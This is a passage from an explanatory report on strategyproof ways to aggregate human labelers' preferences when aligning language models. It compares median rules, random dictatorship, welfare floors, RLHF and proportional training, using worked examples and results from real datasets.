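The loss in average welfare is at most proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors and the coverage of the data. The second term comes from estimation error. If the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep this term constant. The bound also holds if labelers exaggerate the strength of their preferences without changing their direction.

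The first term disappears as the number of labelers grows only if the median of their weights approaches the mean. This requires the median and mean of the underlying population to be equal, as they are when weights are spread symmetrically. Suppose nine in ten students give information about the Pell Grant a weight of −1 and one in ten gives it a weight of 20. The mean is 1.1 and the median is −1. However many students provide labels, the median rule leaves the information out, although including it would maximise average welfare. The method can therefore fail a minority with strong preferences, which is often the group that pluralistic alignment is meant to help.

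The March 2025 version of the paper has no experiments, so it does not show how large the errors would be in practice.

### Describing a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume linear utilities, but study a model that chooses between two responses to each query. They summarise a model by its *impact vector*, which lists how much its choices change the average of each feature compared with tossing a coin for every query.

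Suppose the features are detail and warmth. In half the queries, the first response is 2 points more detailed than the second. In the other half, it is 2 points more detailed but 2 points colder. A model that always picks the first response in the first kind of query and picks either response with equal probability in the second kind has an impact of (0.5, 0). A model that always picks the first response has an impact of (1, −0.5). Someone who gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3 gains 0.5 from the first model and loses 0.5 from the second.

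Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries in a model's impact vector, with weights specific to that person. Two models with the same impact therefore give each person the same welfare, even if they answer individual queries differently. The set of achievable impacts is convex, so a mixture of two models' impacts is also achievable. Any impact in the interior of this set can come from a single model with fixed parameters, and models can get arbitrarily close to any impact on the boundary.

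### Voting on each query

The menu description from the start of the report also applies to impacts. It does not give a developer a practical list of strategyproof rules, so Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a large family of them.

For every query, each person's reported weights imply a vote for the response they prefer. The rule turns these votes into the probability that the model chooses each response, and an extra vote for a response must never make it less likely. If everyone votes for the same response, the model must always choose it. Within these limits, the developer can use a majority vote, require a larger majority or give some people more influence over certain queries.

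Every rule in this family is strategyproof because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, and they do best on each query by voting for the response they prefer. Reporting their true weights casts that vote on every query.

If the two responses to each query differ in only one feature, the achievable impacts form a box, and majority voting on every query gives the same result as the median method with known weights. Voting by query can work without a box, but only if each query has just two possible responses. A chatbot can write countless answers to a question. With three or more possible responses, majority voting has its usual problems, although random dictatorship still works.

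### Why Gibbard's 1977 theorem allows fewer rules

Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers rules that use chance. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) explains that, by this theorem, a rule must be random dictatorship with equal chances for everyone if it treats everyone alike, chooses any option that everyone ranks first, and makes honesty optimal for all possible utilities.

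Majority voting on each query also treats everyone alike and follows unanimous wishes. It is strategyproof in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model because linear utilities rule out some preferences that Gibbard's theorem allows.

Suppose three people vote on two queries that ask a chatbot to judge similar conduct by two political parties. Person 1 most wants the lenient response to both, would accept the strict response to both, and strongly dislikes treating the parties differently. The other two disagree about the first query and both want the strict response to the second. If person 1 votes honestly, the chatbot is lenient in the first case and strict in the second. If person 1 instead votes for the strict response to the first query, the chatbot is strict in both cases, which person 1 prefers.

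Linear utilities exclude this preference. The values of being lenient twice and being strict twice must add up to the same total as the values of the two inconsistent outcomes, so Person 1 can't prefer both consistent outcomes to both inconsistent ones. But real people may care about consistency across answers, and the guarantee does not cover those who do.

Lederer assumes instead that people like their favourite much more than their second choice. One rule picks an alternative with certainty if all but k people rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for anyone whose gap in value between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. With k = 1, this includes someone who values three answers at 1, 0.4 and 0. If people may be nearly indifferent between their top two, no efficient strategyproof rule can be much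 more decisive than random dictatorship.

The rule could also rank the answers, as a reward model does, instead of picking a single winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that with at least five answers and an even number of people, no such rule can be strategyproof, treat everyone alike, and respect every unanimous preference between two answers. This result assumes that people want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible.

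### Random dictatorship in a single model

A developer could implement random dictatorship by training a separate model for each person and drawing one at random for every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is usually unnecessary, because a single model can achieve the average of everyone's ideal impacts. That model can give each person the same average welfare as the lottery, with its own randomness replacing the draw. It reproduces only the average impact, so it may not match the lottery on each query.

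Random dictatorship is proportional in the sense that a group with 10% of the draws determines 10% of the average impact. The group's benefit need not be proportional, because the other 90% may work against it. In the worst case, the group is worse off than under a coin toss, by 80% of the most it could have gained over one. Measured from the worst possible model for the group, its welfare is always at least 10% of the range between its worst and best models.

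Wojtowicz and colleagues compared random dictatorship with the utilitarian optimum on four datasets of real choices. In the table, the majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who favour each response.

| Dataset | Choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Which of two patients should get a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Which of two language model responses is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
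| 412 Food Rescue | Which organisation should receive donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Whom to save in a trolley problem | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship lost less welfare when people agreed more. When choices were close to deterministic, it also distributed welfare more equally than ordinary RLHF or the utilitarian optimum. But under all three, some of the 2,387 people in Community Alignment did worse than they would have with a coin toss.

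These results use preferences that the researchers estimated from people's choices, and nobody had a reason to lie. The estimates are weakest for Moral Machine, where the linear model correctly predicted only 60% of held-out choices, so some of the apparent disagreement there may be estimation error. Allowing for simple nonlinear preferences changed the results little. Across the four datasets, assuming linear preferences when they were nonlinear reduced welfare by at most 4% of the achievable level.

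### How the choice of zero changes the loss

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal welfare. This is consistent with its guarantee of 1/k because the two results measure welfare from different zero points.

Suppose nine people each prefer the first response to every query by 1, and a tenth prefers the second by 100. Random dictatorship gives the first response 90% of the time.

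| Zero point | Total welfare at the optimum | Total welfare under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 45.5 | −36.4 |
| Each person's less preferred response | 100 | 18.1 |

The loss is 81.9 in both rows. With the second zero point, nobody's welfare can be negative, so random dictatorship guarantees at least a tenth of the optimum when there are ten people. With the first, which sets zero at tossing a coin, total welfare under random dictatorship can be near zero or negative, so it doesn't guarantee any fraction of the optimum. The percentages lost in the four datasets also use the coin toss as zero, and they would be smaller with the second zero point.

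The two proofs also cover different rules. The unbounded loss applies to random dictatorships, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound limits what any strategyproof method can guarantee.

### Floors on individual harm

A developer who worries about the people who do worse than a coin toss could maximise total welfare subject to a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors, including one that prevents anyone from doing worse than a coin toss and one that guarantees each person at least what random dictatorship would give them. In Community Alignment, the floors removed the worst outcomes but reduced average welfare. Most of that reduction was due to a small number of people whose floors were binding.

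The result still maximizes a weighted sum, but people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. That weight depends on everyone's reports, so the argument that fixed weighted sums are implementable no longer applies.

Suppose two queries are equally common and the floor is a coin toss. The table shows how much each person prefers the first response to the second.

| | Query A | Query B |
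|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 2, honest report | −2 | 1 |
| Person 2, false report | −2 | 0.2 |

Without a floor, the model would always give the first response, and person 2's welfare would average 0.25 below that of a coin toss. The floor doubles person 2's weight, so the model gives the first response to query A only 75% of the time. This raises person 2's welfare to zero, the same as a coin toss. If person 2 understates the benefit from query B, the model gives the first response to query A only 55% of the time. Person 2's true welfare then rises to 0.2, while person 1's falls from 0.75 to 0.35.

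Payments cannot fix this either. Someone with true values of −1.9 and 0.2 would mind the first response to query A less than person 2 does but would get it less often, which violates weak monotonicity. Like max-min, floors therefore let people get more protection by appearing to benefit less.

### When RLHF rewards exaggeration

Both papers discuss RLHF but study different procedures. Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulate methods that estimate each labeler's rewards and then look for the policy that maximises their sum or minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a developer who pools all the labels, fits one model to them and uses that model's choice probabilities directly. Fitting makes the average features of the model's choices match those of the labelers' choices, so the model has the same impact as one that answers each query by copying a randomly drawn labeler.

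Whether a labeler can gain by exaggerating depends on what counts as an honest label. When labels are noiseless, an honest labeler always picks the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, so exaggerating gives them no more influence.

In the noisy version, a labeler who reports honestly and has a reward gap of 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above chance. By always picking it, they can raise that margin to 50 points and more than double their influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler with noisy labels can always gain by exaggerating a little more. RLHF with noisy labels is therefore manipulable according to both papers.

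Picking the preferred response every time is honest in the noiseless model but dishonest in the noisy one. A developer could make it the honest report by telling labelers to choose whichever response they prefer, even if the difference is small. People may be able to follow this instruction fairly consistently, since those in the kidney data reversed themselves on only 6.9% of repeated questions. But the labels would then reveal little about how strongly people feel, and methods that maximise the sum or the minimum need that information.

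The noiseless result also requires training and deployment to use the same mix of queries. It does not hold if the developer trains the model to maximise the learned reward, because people can then gain by lying even when labels are noiseless, as in the earlier Borda example.

### Proportional training from pooled comparisons

As with pairwise calibrated reward models, comparisons between three or more answers can fail to reveal which answer people like best. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses two populations to show how this affects random dictatorship.

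| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Rank x, y, z | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Rank y, x, z | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rank z, x, y | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rank z, y, x | 0 | 1/3 |

Both populations produce the same result for every pair of answers. But random dictatorship would choose each answer a third of the time in the first population, and would never choose y in the second. Therefore, a developer who sees only pooled comparisons can't implement random dictatorship over the three answers. This does not contradict Wojtowicz and colleagues' result, because each of their queries has only two responses.

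The paper instead estimates, for each answer, the largest share of people who could rank it first. If only a third of people prefer y to x, at most a third can rank y first. The upper limits in the example are 2/3 for x and 1/3 each for y and z. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. In both populations, every group's favourite gets at least three quarters of its proportional share.

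With M possible answers, no method that uses pooled comparisons can guarantee a group's favourite answer more than 2/M of its proportional share. For ten answers, the limit is 20% of that share.

Groups can still gain by lying. In the second population, the people who rank z first could falsely rank x above y. Answer y would then lose every comparison with x, its upper limit would fall to zero, and z's probability would rise from 25% to 33%. This helps the group if it cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer, as the paper assumes. If the group values y half as much as z, it loses more from y's disappearance than it gains from z's increase.

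The general limit on the effect of such lies is loose, since a group with 10% of the population might raise its favourite answer's probability to as much as 55%. The limit is tighter if at least half the population prefers some other answer to the group's favourite. In that case, a group smaller than half the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above 50%.

In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group that lied could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF. The gain was 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no alternative beats on average. It was less than 0.1 points under a version of the new method that slightly favours widely supported films.

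The fully proportional version gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF and NLHF gave some favourites nothing. But its choices were less popular, beating a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

The paper also reports training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for simulated populations split 80 to 20. It compares its method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the groups disagreed about style, the paper's method gave the worst-served group 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under DPO. When they disagreed about the level of expertise, it gave that group 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. These tests did not include strategic labelers.
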